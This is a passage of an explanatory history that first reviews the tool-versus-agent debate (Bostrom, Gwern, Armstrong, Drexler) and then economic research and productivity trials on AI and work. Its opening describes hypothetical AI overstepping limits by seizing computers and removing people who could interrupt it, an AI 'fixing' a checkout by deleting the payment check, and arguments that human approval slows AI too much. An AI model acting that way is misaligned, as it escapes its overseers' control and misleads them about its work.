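Bostrom worried that a tool could be dangerous during Karnofsky's first step, the calculation. Gwern quotes passages in which Bostrom describes a programmer who specifies only what would count as success, much as in Ashby's scheme for amplifying intelligence, and leaves a powerful search to find a solution. The program has to determine where to search first and how to use its computing power. A sufficiently capable program might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. If the program can act on that plan while it is still calculating, no one gets a chance to judge the answer. Bostrom concluded that it could then be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers can see what it is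 trying to achieve.

This requires a program that can plan its own search and reach things outside itself. A map service that ranks routes does neither in any worrying way. Gwern regarded the danger as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, proved good at imitating agents despite being trained only to predict text.

A tool could also lead to an agent even if it works as intended. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan its owner can carry out with the available resources. Those resources include money, energy and the AI itself, which may be the most effective. An honest tool might therefore advise its owner to use it as an agent.

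### What an approval step costs

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, since nearly all the software he knew could run that way. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was noticing only the software that interacts with people. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In Yudkowsky's view, designers include a person when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which is usually not the case.

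Gwern made this into an argument about competition, using Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only one part of it speeds up. If a person takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. More generally, if the person's share of the time is h, the speed can rise by a factor of 1/h at most. A rival who removes the person avoids this limit, and may win even with a less accurate program if it is much faster or cheaper. Gwern added that people who rarely need to intervene lose the skill to do it well.

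Suppose an online shop's checkout fails. An AI needs twenty steps and ten minutes to read the error logs, find the fault, write a fix, test it on a copy of the shop and install it. A programmer takes fifteen minutes to notice and respond to each approval request.

| Arrangement | Repair time | Repair time if the AI becomes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| One approval, before installation | 25 minutes | 16 minutes |
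| Approval of every step | 5 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 1 minute |

Most of the steps only read records or change the copy, so approving them takes hours and adds very little safety. The approval before installation adds much more. The AI may have "fixed" the checkout by deleting the check that the customer has paid, so that orders go through again but without payment. A programmer who sees three deleted lines will probably catch this. If the fix runs to 4,000 lines and arrives in the middle of the night, the programmer will probably glance at the test results and approve it, and the shop will have waited fifteen minutes without being any safer.

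A shop can usually wait that long, but a firm that trades on price differences lasting microseconds can't. It can still set limits in advance on what its program may buy, and the quality of those limits matters a great deal. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could involve many people in its trading decisions and stay profitable.

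How much human supervision slows an AI depends on how often the AI has to stop and ask. Grace noted that a daily check would slow it little if it did an enormous amount of work in between. Gwern's argument is therefore very strong against requiring approval for every action, but much weaker against supervision in general.

### Whether acting makes an AI more capable

Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. Part of the argument is almost true by definition. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match a tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. This assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act.

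A program that chooses its own experiments can learn from much less data. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each experiment shows only whether a sample melted at one temperature. If the temperatures are picked at random, it needs on the order of a thousand experiments to get within a degree. If it chooses them itself, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes only ten. Gwern cites theoretical results with this pattern, in which the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε for random data but only with log(1/ε) for well-chosen data, where ε is the acceptable error.

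His best-known example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then played against itself and improved from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in those games.

However, AlphaGo's practice moves affected only a simulated board. Gwern counts many things as actions, including which part of a picture a program examines and which examples it trains on, and few of these would worry someone who wants a person to approve what an AI does in the world. An AI can learn by acting in a simulation and then serve as an adviser. Language models also fit this half of the argument poorly, since they acquired broad abilities mainly by predicting a fixed body of text, though their makers later added training by trial and error.

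Gwern's remarks on Google Maps are a stronger objection to Karnofsky's proposal. Google presumably tests changes to the service on its users and keeps those that increase use and advertising revenue. Millions of drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and the new traffic data goes back into the service. Nobody approves the combined effect, even though every driver can ignore the advice.

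### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler thought both sides had paid too much attention to the single artificial mind. His slides from January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, start from the observation that AI systems perform tasks. Research and development is also a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it piece by piece, including the development of better AI. The result would be a growing range of services that together could do anything a general agent could. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Olivia Lee, 2021) defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

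In one of Drexler's examples, a translation service could draw on vast knowledge of the world and translate better than any person, yet have no task beyond translating the text it is given. Drexler allowed for agents but treated them as one kind of product among others. He called his model mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive.

He also addressed the problem of delay, arguing that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside the fastest part of the process and save closer checks for products that act in the world. He saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. The short time needed for approval supports him there, since a company that takes three months to decide on a merger loses little from a day's review, at least while its rivals are equally slow.

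Bostrom had objected to this kind of plan in advance. In another passage that Gwern quotes, he says that a modern economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before the work was finished. He argues that software that could learn new tasks by itself would be far more useful, and would amount to general intelligence. Drexler replies that one of the services would develop new services. The two men largely agree on what AI will be able to do, but disagree about whether any one system needs broad aims to do it.

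A harder problem for Drexler is that some customers would prefer an agent. Bounded services suit someone who wants a translation or a bridge design, but someone who wants to get rich without supervising anything would rather give one agent a bank account and tell it to make money. Drexler warned that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, and said that the conditions for keeping agent-like behaviour from emerging needed more study. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo considered Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions.

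Agents have spread since 2025, as Gwern predicted on economic grounds. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that AI companies are building agents because customers want them. Many of these agents still do limited jobs that people give them, as Drexler expected of agents sold as products.

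## 2018 to 2023: the economic case against imitating people

An AI agent can do a limited job exactly as its owner wants and still put somebody out of work. While AI researchers argued about tools and agents, several economists studied this other harm. In their models, the harm depends mostly on which tasks machines take over and whether new tasks appear for people.

### How automation changes pay

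The elasticity formula that Steele and Cruz use shows that wages can fall when AI gets more weight in production, but it does not explain what changes the weight. Starting in 2018, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model that explains this, building on earlier work by Joseph Zeira. They treat output as the result of many tasks. Serving a restaurant meal, for example, involves ordering ingredients, cooking, carrying plates and adding up the bill. The employer gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and new tasks move work back to people.

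To see what this does to pay, arrange all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, starting with those that suit machines best. Machines do everything from 0 up to a point θ (theta), and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, every task accounts for the same amount of spending, so the labour share is 1 − θ. The average wage w is the labour share times output Y, divided by the number of workers L:

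w = (1 − θ) × Y / L

Suppose automation raises θ by a small amount, Δθ, while employment stays the same. The wage then changes by approximately

Δw/w = ΔY/Y − Δθ/(1 − θ)

The last term is the *displacement effect*, in which workers receive a smaller share of output because they do fewer of the tasks. The growth in output, ΔY/Y, is the *productivity effect*, in which cheaper production makes the economy larger and so raises demand for the tasks that people still do.

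The size of the productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. If the economy has a fixed number of workers and machines, output grows by

ΔY/Y = Δθ × ln(cost with a person / cost with a machine)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the machine is only just cheaper than the person, the logarithm is close to zero and almost nothing offsets the displacement. With a labour share of 60%, the two effects cancel out when the logarithm equals 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which means that the person costs 5.3 times as much as the machine. So automating one more task raises the average wage only if the machine does it for less than about a fifth of the human cost. (Wages do better if the economy also builds more machines over time.)

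Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with small savings "so-so". *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, a criticism of their work by the Tax Foundation, a think tank, uses self-checkout machines as an example. The machines leave cashiers with less to do but make hardly anyone more productive. The Tax Foundation objects that former cashiers can do something else useful. They can, but the formula already assumes that everyone who loses a task moves to another one, and the wage can still fall.

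The same logic applies to larger changes. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, and automation then cuts the labour share from 60% to 50% while employment stays the same. The average wage rises only if half of the new output is more than 60, so output has to grow by more than 20%.

| Output after automation | Paid to workers | Change in average wage | Paid to owners of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
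| 110 | 55 | −8% | 55 |
| 120 | 60 | none | 60 |
| 130 | 65 | +8% | 65 |

If output grows by 10%, from 100 to 110, and the owners' income rises from 40 to 55, workers' income falls from 60 to 55. The country is richer, but its average worker is poorer. New tasks for workers can reverse the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and find that it always raises the labour share. If new tasks raised that share from 50% to 55%, workers would receive 60.5 of the 110, slightly more than their original 60.

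Acemoglu and Restrepo blame the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades on faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) reports that the labour share in private business outside farming fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017. Output per person doubled in that time, but the median wage rose by only 16% after inflation.

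However, a fall from 63% to 56% lowers the average wage by only 11% for a given output. Most of the gap between output and the median wage must have other causes, such as faster growth in the highest salaries. Automation may have contributed to those salaries' growth, but a model with one kind of worker cannot show it. Trade is another possible cause. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick called the evidence on imports and offshoring quite strong, and found only a modest link between an industry's exposure to automation and its job losses.

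### The Turing Trap, premise by premise

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) added an argument about power. The likeness in his "human-like AI" is in results, and he avoids the phrase "human-level" because intelligence has no single scale: a 1970s pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone alive. His argument has four premises:

1. Human-like AI substitutes for human work.
2. People lose bargaining power when machines can replace them.
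3. Once people have lost that power, they cannot easily change the outcome.
4. AI that augments people creates more value, because it can go beyond what people already do.

He concludes that society should stop favouring automation over augmentation. He does not want to slow technology down, and he counts higher productivity and relief from dangerous or dull work among automation's benefits.

The premise about substitution is nearly true by definition if the AI matches people at most tasks and costs less. Brynjolfsson's own evidence showed that such AI was still a long way off in 2022. In 2018 he, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most of them, but could not do every task in any of them. AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but it was not very good at the job's 26 other tasks, such as comforting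 a worried patient. The premise therefore applies mainly where AI can do nearly all of a job, or where a company can rearrange the job around it.

Brynjolfsson argues that workers' bargaining power comes largely from what they know. Nobody can know everything that even a medium-sized business needs, so employers depend on many people who each know a part of it. An employer can't own the knowledge in a worker's head and loses it when the worker leaves, but once that knowledge is in software, a company can own, copy and sell it.

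He supports this with the theory of incomplete contracts, which covers agreements that can't anticipate every situation. When something unforeseen happens, whoever controls an asset that the others need has more bargaining power. Suppose only one mechanic knows how to keep an old ferry's engine running. The ferry company can't operate without her, so she earns a good wage and has some influence over the timetable. If a program learns from her repair notes and can guide any mechanic, she loses both, although she is as skilled as ever.

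A government could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money. Brynjolfsson accepts that this would work in principle, but he expects it to be fragile, because people who contribute nothing the economy needs can't do much if the owners change their minds. This is why he uses the word "trap". He compares the plan to free trade, where economists promised that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and broke the promise.

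This premise has the least support, and the comparison with trade partly counts against it. Brynjolfsson himself says the losers' anger fed a populist backlash that led to import tariffs, so people who had lost economic power still had enough political power to change government policy. The trap he fears would require people to lose political power as well. That might happen if most people, rather than the workers of some industries and regions, became unnecessary to the economy, but free trade offers no example of it.

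### What the ancient Greeks would have gained

Brynjolfsson supports the premise about value with a thought experiment. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his time, they would have herded sheep, made clay pots, woven tunics, repaired carts and chanted over the sick. The Greeks would have had lives of leisure and plenty of pots, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. According to Brynjolfsson, most of the value created since then came from new goods and services, not from cheaper versions of old ones. He adds that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

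He makes the same point about bookshops. If Jeff Bezos had put robot cashiers in existing shops, he would have cut costs a little. Amazon instead changed how customers find and buy books, and offered a far larger selection at any hour.

The Greek example works because it assumes a fixed list of tasks. Daedalus automates pottery and weaving but apparently not invention. If his machines had matched the Greeks at everything, they could also have invented and produced goods that no Greek had thought of. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument against copying existing jobs one by one, but a much weaker one against AI that can do research, which could supply new goods without human help.

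Brynjolfsson's premises about how bargaining power affects who benefits still apply, perhaps more strongly, to an economy where machines do the inventing. But in such an economy, augmentation might no longer create more wealth than imitation. People might have to accept slower growth to keep their bargaining power, which is a harder case to make to voters than the one in his essay.

### Why companies might automate too much

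Brynjolfsson argues that companies may choose automation even when augmentation is more valuable, because market prices do not reflect all of the costs. A company that dismisses workers saves their wages but does not pay for the effects on their families and towns, where job losses often bring crime and drug abuse. He also names three groups with their own reasons to prefer automation.

Technologists like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the tasks are possible and useful. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student can pick something people do and ask for a machine that does it. Finding a useful task that neither people nor machines have done before is much harder.

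Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had complained about this habit in the essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018). An ultrasound scan had shown white spots that suggested a raised risk of Down's syndrome in his unborn child. Jordan found that the risk figures came from an older study that used a lower-resolution machine, and suspected that the newer machine was showing harmless specks. A program that imitated the doctor would have repeated the error. Medicine needed a system that kept track of where its data came from, and Jordan wanted researchers to work more on such systems and less on what he called human-imitative AI.

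Executives can easily give a machine a task that somebody already does, because they do not have to reorganise the business and can compare results before and after. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company, and managers can cut costs themselves, whereas finding new customers depends on the market. Investors also like companies that can grow without hiring.

Policymakers encourage automation through the tax system. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to earn $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay tax on their profits, but only the company with employees pays payroll tax, and its employees also pay income tax. The comparison is a little unfair, because the company with employees has produced their wages on top of its $1 billion profit, so there is more income to tax.

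Tax rates are better evidence. A 1986 reform made the top US federal rates on wages and long-term capital gains equal, but by 2021 they were 37% and 20%. A 2025 law made the 37% rate permanent, according to Wisconsin Pressbooks' *Appendix* on the changes.

### Whether taxes cause automation

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the effective tax rate on labour was 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the public benefits that people give up when they find work. They estimated that the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after a reform in 2017.

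About half of the decline between 2000 and the 2010s came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of a machine sooner. If a company that pays 21% tax on its profits buys a machine for $100,000, deducting the cost saves it $21,000 in tax. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, and the interest rate is 5%, those savings are worth about $19,100 on the day of purchase, so deducting everything at once is worth about $1,900 more. If the company borrows to buy the machine, it can deduct the interest too, which may turn the tax into a subsidy.

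Economists call the faster deduction "bonus depreciation." The 2017 reform let companies deduct the full cost at once, but the allowance was due to shrink to 40% for 2025 and 20% for 2026. The 2025 law restored the full deduction permanently. The House Ways and Means Committee's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America's Economic Growth* (2025) lists this first among the law's benefits, and Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* includes it among the law's key provisions. So the tax system has moved further in the direction that Brynjolfsson warned about.

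In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, whereas in reality labour is taxed more than capital. Moving from the rates of the 2010s to these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%, raise employment by 4%, and raise labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. The gain in welfare would be fairly small, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption.

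These numbers depend on how strongly savers respond to taxes. In the model, savers supply 0.65% more capital when they keep 1% more of their returns. Zwick cited estimates of 6% to 14%. The economist Robert Hall thought the response might be unlimited, in which case the best tax on capital would be around 10%, close to the actual rate in the 2010s. Restrepo answered that employment and welfare still improve if savers respond more strongly than the model assumes. Zwick also noted that bonus depreciation changes only the timing of a deduction, so it is worth little when interest rates are low. At 1% interest, the company in the example would gain about $400 instead of $1,900.

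If governments can't set the best rates, the model supports an extra tax on machines in tasks where people still have an advantage. Lawrence Katz, another commentator, doubted that tax officials could tell which machines those are. Driverless lorries, for example, might make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets open for perishable food, with new jobs in local delivery, even though they might look like so-so automation that replaces drivers and saves little. Katz also cited French research in which automation raised employment in industries that face foreign competition, presumably by helping them keep customers.

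The most direct evidence on machines and jobs goes against the theory. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, followed US factories from 1997 to 2011 and compared the third that benefited most from bonus depreciation with the rest. By 2011 those factories had gained 7.8% in capital and 9.5% in employment relative to the rest. The gain was 11.5% among production workers, whom machines might be expected to replace. Lower costs let the factories produce more, which accounted for about 90% of the extra demand for production workers. Wages and productivity did not rise.

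Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, found a similar pattern across US counties, with more jobs but no increase in average earnings. But employment rose and then levelled off while capital kept growing, which suggests that companies could more easily substitute machines for people when they had longer to adjust.

Both studies cover equipment from an earlier period and provide little evidence about AI software. Curtis and colleagues also compare factories with one another, so some of the jobs gained may have come from competitors. Even so, there is much better evidence that US taxes favour machines than that this has put many people out of work. Cheap equipment seems to have complemented factory workers, at least for a decade, without raising their pay.

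### Taxi drivers and navigation software

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation*, published by Brookings in June 2023. They argued that imitating people can be good for most workers, as long as the machine imitates a skill that few people have.

London taxi drivers are their main example. Since 1865 drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets known as the Knowledge, which usually takes three or four years of study. Now anyone with a phone can find the best route for free. The software automates something people already did, as Brynjolfsson warns against, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. But it also allowed people who could drive but didn't know the streets to do similar work through companies such as Uber. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times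 as many people drove for Uber alone.

The taxi drivers lost the extra pay their rare skill had earned them, and many more people gained access to the work. Passengers presumably gained too, since they had more cars to choose from. But the American figures overstate the effect of navigation software, because Uber also depended on an app that matched drivers with passengers and on avoiding many cities' limits on taxi licences. A count of drivers also does not measure their hours or earnings.

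In a small model that Brookings published with the examples, a product requires two tasks, and only trained workers can do the harder one well. Suppose a trained worker spends half a day on each task and makes one unit, worth 1.00. An untrained worker can't do this job profitably and earns 0.40 a day elsewhere. If an AI takes over the harder task, either worker can spend the whole day on the easier one and make, say, 1.30 units, allowing for some loss from splitting up the work. If the AI costs 0.10 per unit, 1.17 remains to pay the worker. The untrained worker's pay can almost triple, and the trained worker no longer has an advantage.

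The three economists call this a Turing Transformation. It requires a large group of people whom the harder task had kept out. If everyone in the trade already has the training, nobody new can enter, and pay may fall. The result is then closer to Brynjolfsson's trap. Even before installing the AI, an employer can use the possibility of doing so to bargain for lower wages for trained workers.

In the model, customers buy everything the newcomers make at the old price. In practice, more taxis probably mean lower fares or longer waits between passengers. That may explain why real taxi drivers lost income, while the trained worker in this example could end up with slightly more.

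Agrawal and his co-authors see the same pattern in other work. Translation software is bad for translators, but an earlier study that Brynjolfsson co-wrote found that it raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5%. If AI could diagnose illnesses, it would threaten the skill that sets doctors apart, but registered nurses might be able to do more for their patients. The United States had 760,000 jobs for doctors in 2021 and about 3 million for registered nurses. Unlike the eBay result, the nursing example is a prediction, and it would also require changes in what the law allows nurses to do.

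The three Brookings economists also give examples of augmentation that increased inequality. The personal computer came partly from Engelbart's programme of strengthening human thought, and it could do things that no person could. It raised the pay of educated workers who knew how to use it and displaced many bookkeepers and clerks, who earned mid-range wages. An engineer's intention to help people is therefore a poor guide to who will benefit. Brynjolfsson wants researchers to aim for things that people cannot do alone, but the Brookings economists would rather they identified skills that command very high pay and built machines to make those skills more widely available.

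### Who owns the skill

Brynjolfsson had already accepted part of this in 2022, when he wrote that most technologies both replace and augment people, and that officials are unlikely to be able to sort them in advance. He therefore preferred broad measures, such as lower taxes on wages and support for training, to rules about particular technologies.

His best answer to the taxi example is about ownership. A London driver's knowledge of the streets belonged to the driver, and no company could take it away or sell it. Now that software contains that knowledge, millions of people can do the work, so a company can easily replace any one of them. The companies that own the software for matching drivers with passengers can set the terms, and each driver has less power than a London taxi driver used to have.

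The model supports this answer if the AI's owner faces little competition. If the owner charges 0.65 per unit instead of 0.10, the untrained worker keeps only about 0.46 of the day's output, compared with the 0.40 they could have earned elsewhere. Brookings acknowledged that owners might capture so much of the value that even the workers most likely to benefit end up no better off.

Competition can prevent this, as it did for maps. Navigation software is free to use, so its owners did not simply collect the money that drivers used to earn for knowing the way. Whether AI companies can charge high prices depends on markets, and neither "The Turing Trap" nor the reply answers that question.

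Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, both at Microsoft, had taken a different approach to ownership in *AI Is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020). They objected to the belief that machines should become independent of people and eventually replace them. AI systems learn from data that people supply, often online and without pay, and Lanier and Weyl thought the term "artificial intelligence" hides those people's work. If companies paid for the data, some of the income from automating a skill would go to the people who had that skill. This would replace some of their lost income, but the company would still own the software.

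The reply to Brynjolfsson also depends on people remaining useful for the easier task. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew enough that airlines employed more pilots than before. Brynjolfsson gives this example himself, but warns that the pattern may not continue and notes that most aircraft on US Navy carriers will probably fly without a pilot on board. Similarly, navigation software let more people who could drive work as taxi drivers, but self-driving cars would remove that opportunity. Agrawal and his co-authors describe what happens when AI can do one part of a job, while the Turing Trap is about AI that can do nearly all of it.

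## 2023 to 2026: experiments on people working with AI

Economists could study AI that does part of a job more cleanly with chatbots than with taxi driving. They could give some workers a chatbot, withhold it from others and compare the results.

### Who gained most in the early trials

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant to them at different times, which let the economists compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that customer sentiment improved and fewer agents quit. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best and most experienced gained little.

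The assistant may have passed the habits of good agents on to the others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the evidence as consistent with that explanation. It also describes a less favorable result from a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they solved the underlying problems, and disrupted the work of the top performers.

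In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested 453 marketers, grant writers, managers and other professionals in early 2023. Each wrote two short pieces, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first piece, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

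People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those who could use it took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. With ChatGPT, writers who had done badly on the first piece improved by one or two points, while those who had done well kept their high grades. Both groups finished about ten minutes sooner. Grades on the first piece also predicted grades on the second less well with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 without it.

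Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use the GPT-4 model. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results. On tasks about inventing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%.

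In a second exercise, consultants who used AI were less accurate. They had to advise on a company's brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that contained subtle clues. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after a short introduction to writing prompts. The researchers called this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier", because two tasks can look equally hard to a person while the AI is good at one and bad at the other.

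That failure came from a 2023 model, and a current model might well find the clue. The more lasting problem is that the consultants had no warning about which kind of task they were facing.

### Why help for novices can hurt experts

When a tool helps weaker workers most, everyone's results become more alike, and people who spent years getting good lose some of their advantage. Suppose the stronger half of the consultants would have scored 30% higher than the weaker half without AI. If the stronger half then improves by 11% and the weaker half by 31%, the lead shrinks to 1.30 × 1.11 / 1.31 − 1, or about 10%. Both groups have improved, but an employer now has less reason to pay extra for experience. Chess engines had a similar effect on grandmasters in centaur tournaments, and the Brookings economists would expect it wherever AI supplies the rare part of a skill.

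Workers who produce more with AI may not be paid more. Noy and Zhang point out that cheaper programming might lead customers to buy far more of it, which would raise employment. They are less sure about advertising, where customers may want roughly the same amount as before and need fewer people to produce it. Pay also depends on which skills are scarce once people work with AI. A company might get the best advertisements from one senior manager who gives ChatGPT general directions, or from ten juniors who write careful prompts and edit the results. The first arrangement would make experience more valuable again.

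The trials measured AI's immediate effect on output and could not settle this. Whitney Zhang told MIT News that the right policy could differ greatly depending on whether AI raises wages for lower-paid workers or for people who already earn a lot.

### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on a particular open-source project, whose code anyone can read and help improve, for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards.

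Each programmer listed work that the project needed. One task was to fix a program for splitting text into sentences, which treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a new sentence. The programmer estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a computer then decided at random whether AI was allowed. The programmers did 246 tasks and were paid $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

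AI increased the time they took by 19%. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning researchers a 38% saving.

METR's trial measured the effect of AI more carefully than many earlier trials. Others had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise both numbers without producing more useful work, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. In METR's trial, the programmers defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. However, 16 people is a small sample, and the likely range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, found evidence for five, and warned that many of these were specific to the setting. Somebody with five years on a project already knows much of what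 an AI has to work out from the code, so it was probably hard for AI to help here.

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The ranges of uncertainty ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both included no change.

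METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were presumably the ones where AI would have saved the most time. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some programmers found it hard to say how long a task took because they did something else while an agent worked on it.

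So METR turned to surveys, although it had shown that people judge their own speed badly. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display hardly matters to the project.

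The survey is weak evidence for the size of the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Together, the late-2025 trial and the survey make it likely that AI now speeds up many experienced programmers, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much.

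### Two tests of a partnership

All these trials measured whether a person does better with AI than without it. A team can do better than the person alone and still fall short of synergy, because the AI alone might have done better than the team.

The difference already showed in the writing experiment. A third of the people with ChatGPT said they had submitted its first draft unchanged. Those who edited it mostly spent a few minutes on superficial changes, and their work got no higher grades than drafts that Noy and Zhang had taken straight from ChatGPT. The professionals had become faster and better, but for the quality of these short pieces they could apparently have left the room. (The tasks suited ChatGPT, as the two economists accept. A third of the participants who did not use it in their jobs found it unhelpful, mostly because it knew nothing about their particular company or customers.)

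In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and applied both tests to the 106 experiments they found that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 comparisons, or "effect sizes". To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

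People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone called this the team's most surprising finding.

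The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger:

| Stronger partner alone | Team compared with that partner |
|---|---|
| Person | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people working with AI did better than the AI alone on one task but not on another. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time and the AI 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time. With pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 90%.

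In every 100 hotel reviews, people and the AI together got four fewer right than the AI alone, so people must have changed four more of its right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. In every 100 bird pictures, they corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments did not test it directly.

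In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between the person and the AI in advance. Those did better by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but three are too few to rule out chance. Results were also better on tasks in which people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, than on tasks in which they chose from fixed options.

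Two limits affect how well these numbers apply today. The analysis left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, where supporters of complementary AI would look for the largest benefits. Most of the AI systems were also old. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments came before the leading language models and often used simple programs that sort things into categories.

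### The same tests with generative AI

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents did nearly all of the work. They followed citations to find studies, read them, copied out the figures and calculated the averages. The agents will keep adding new studies. The October version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis.

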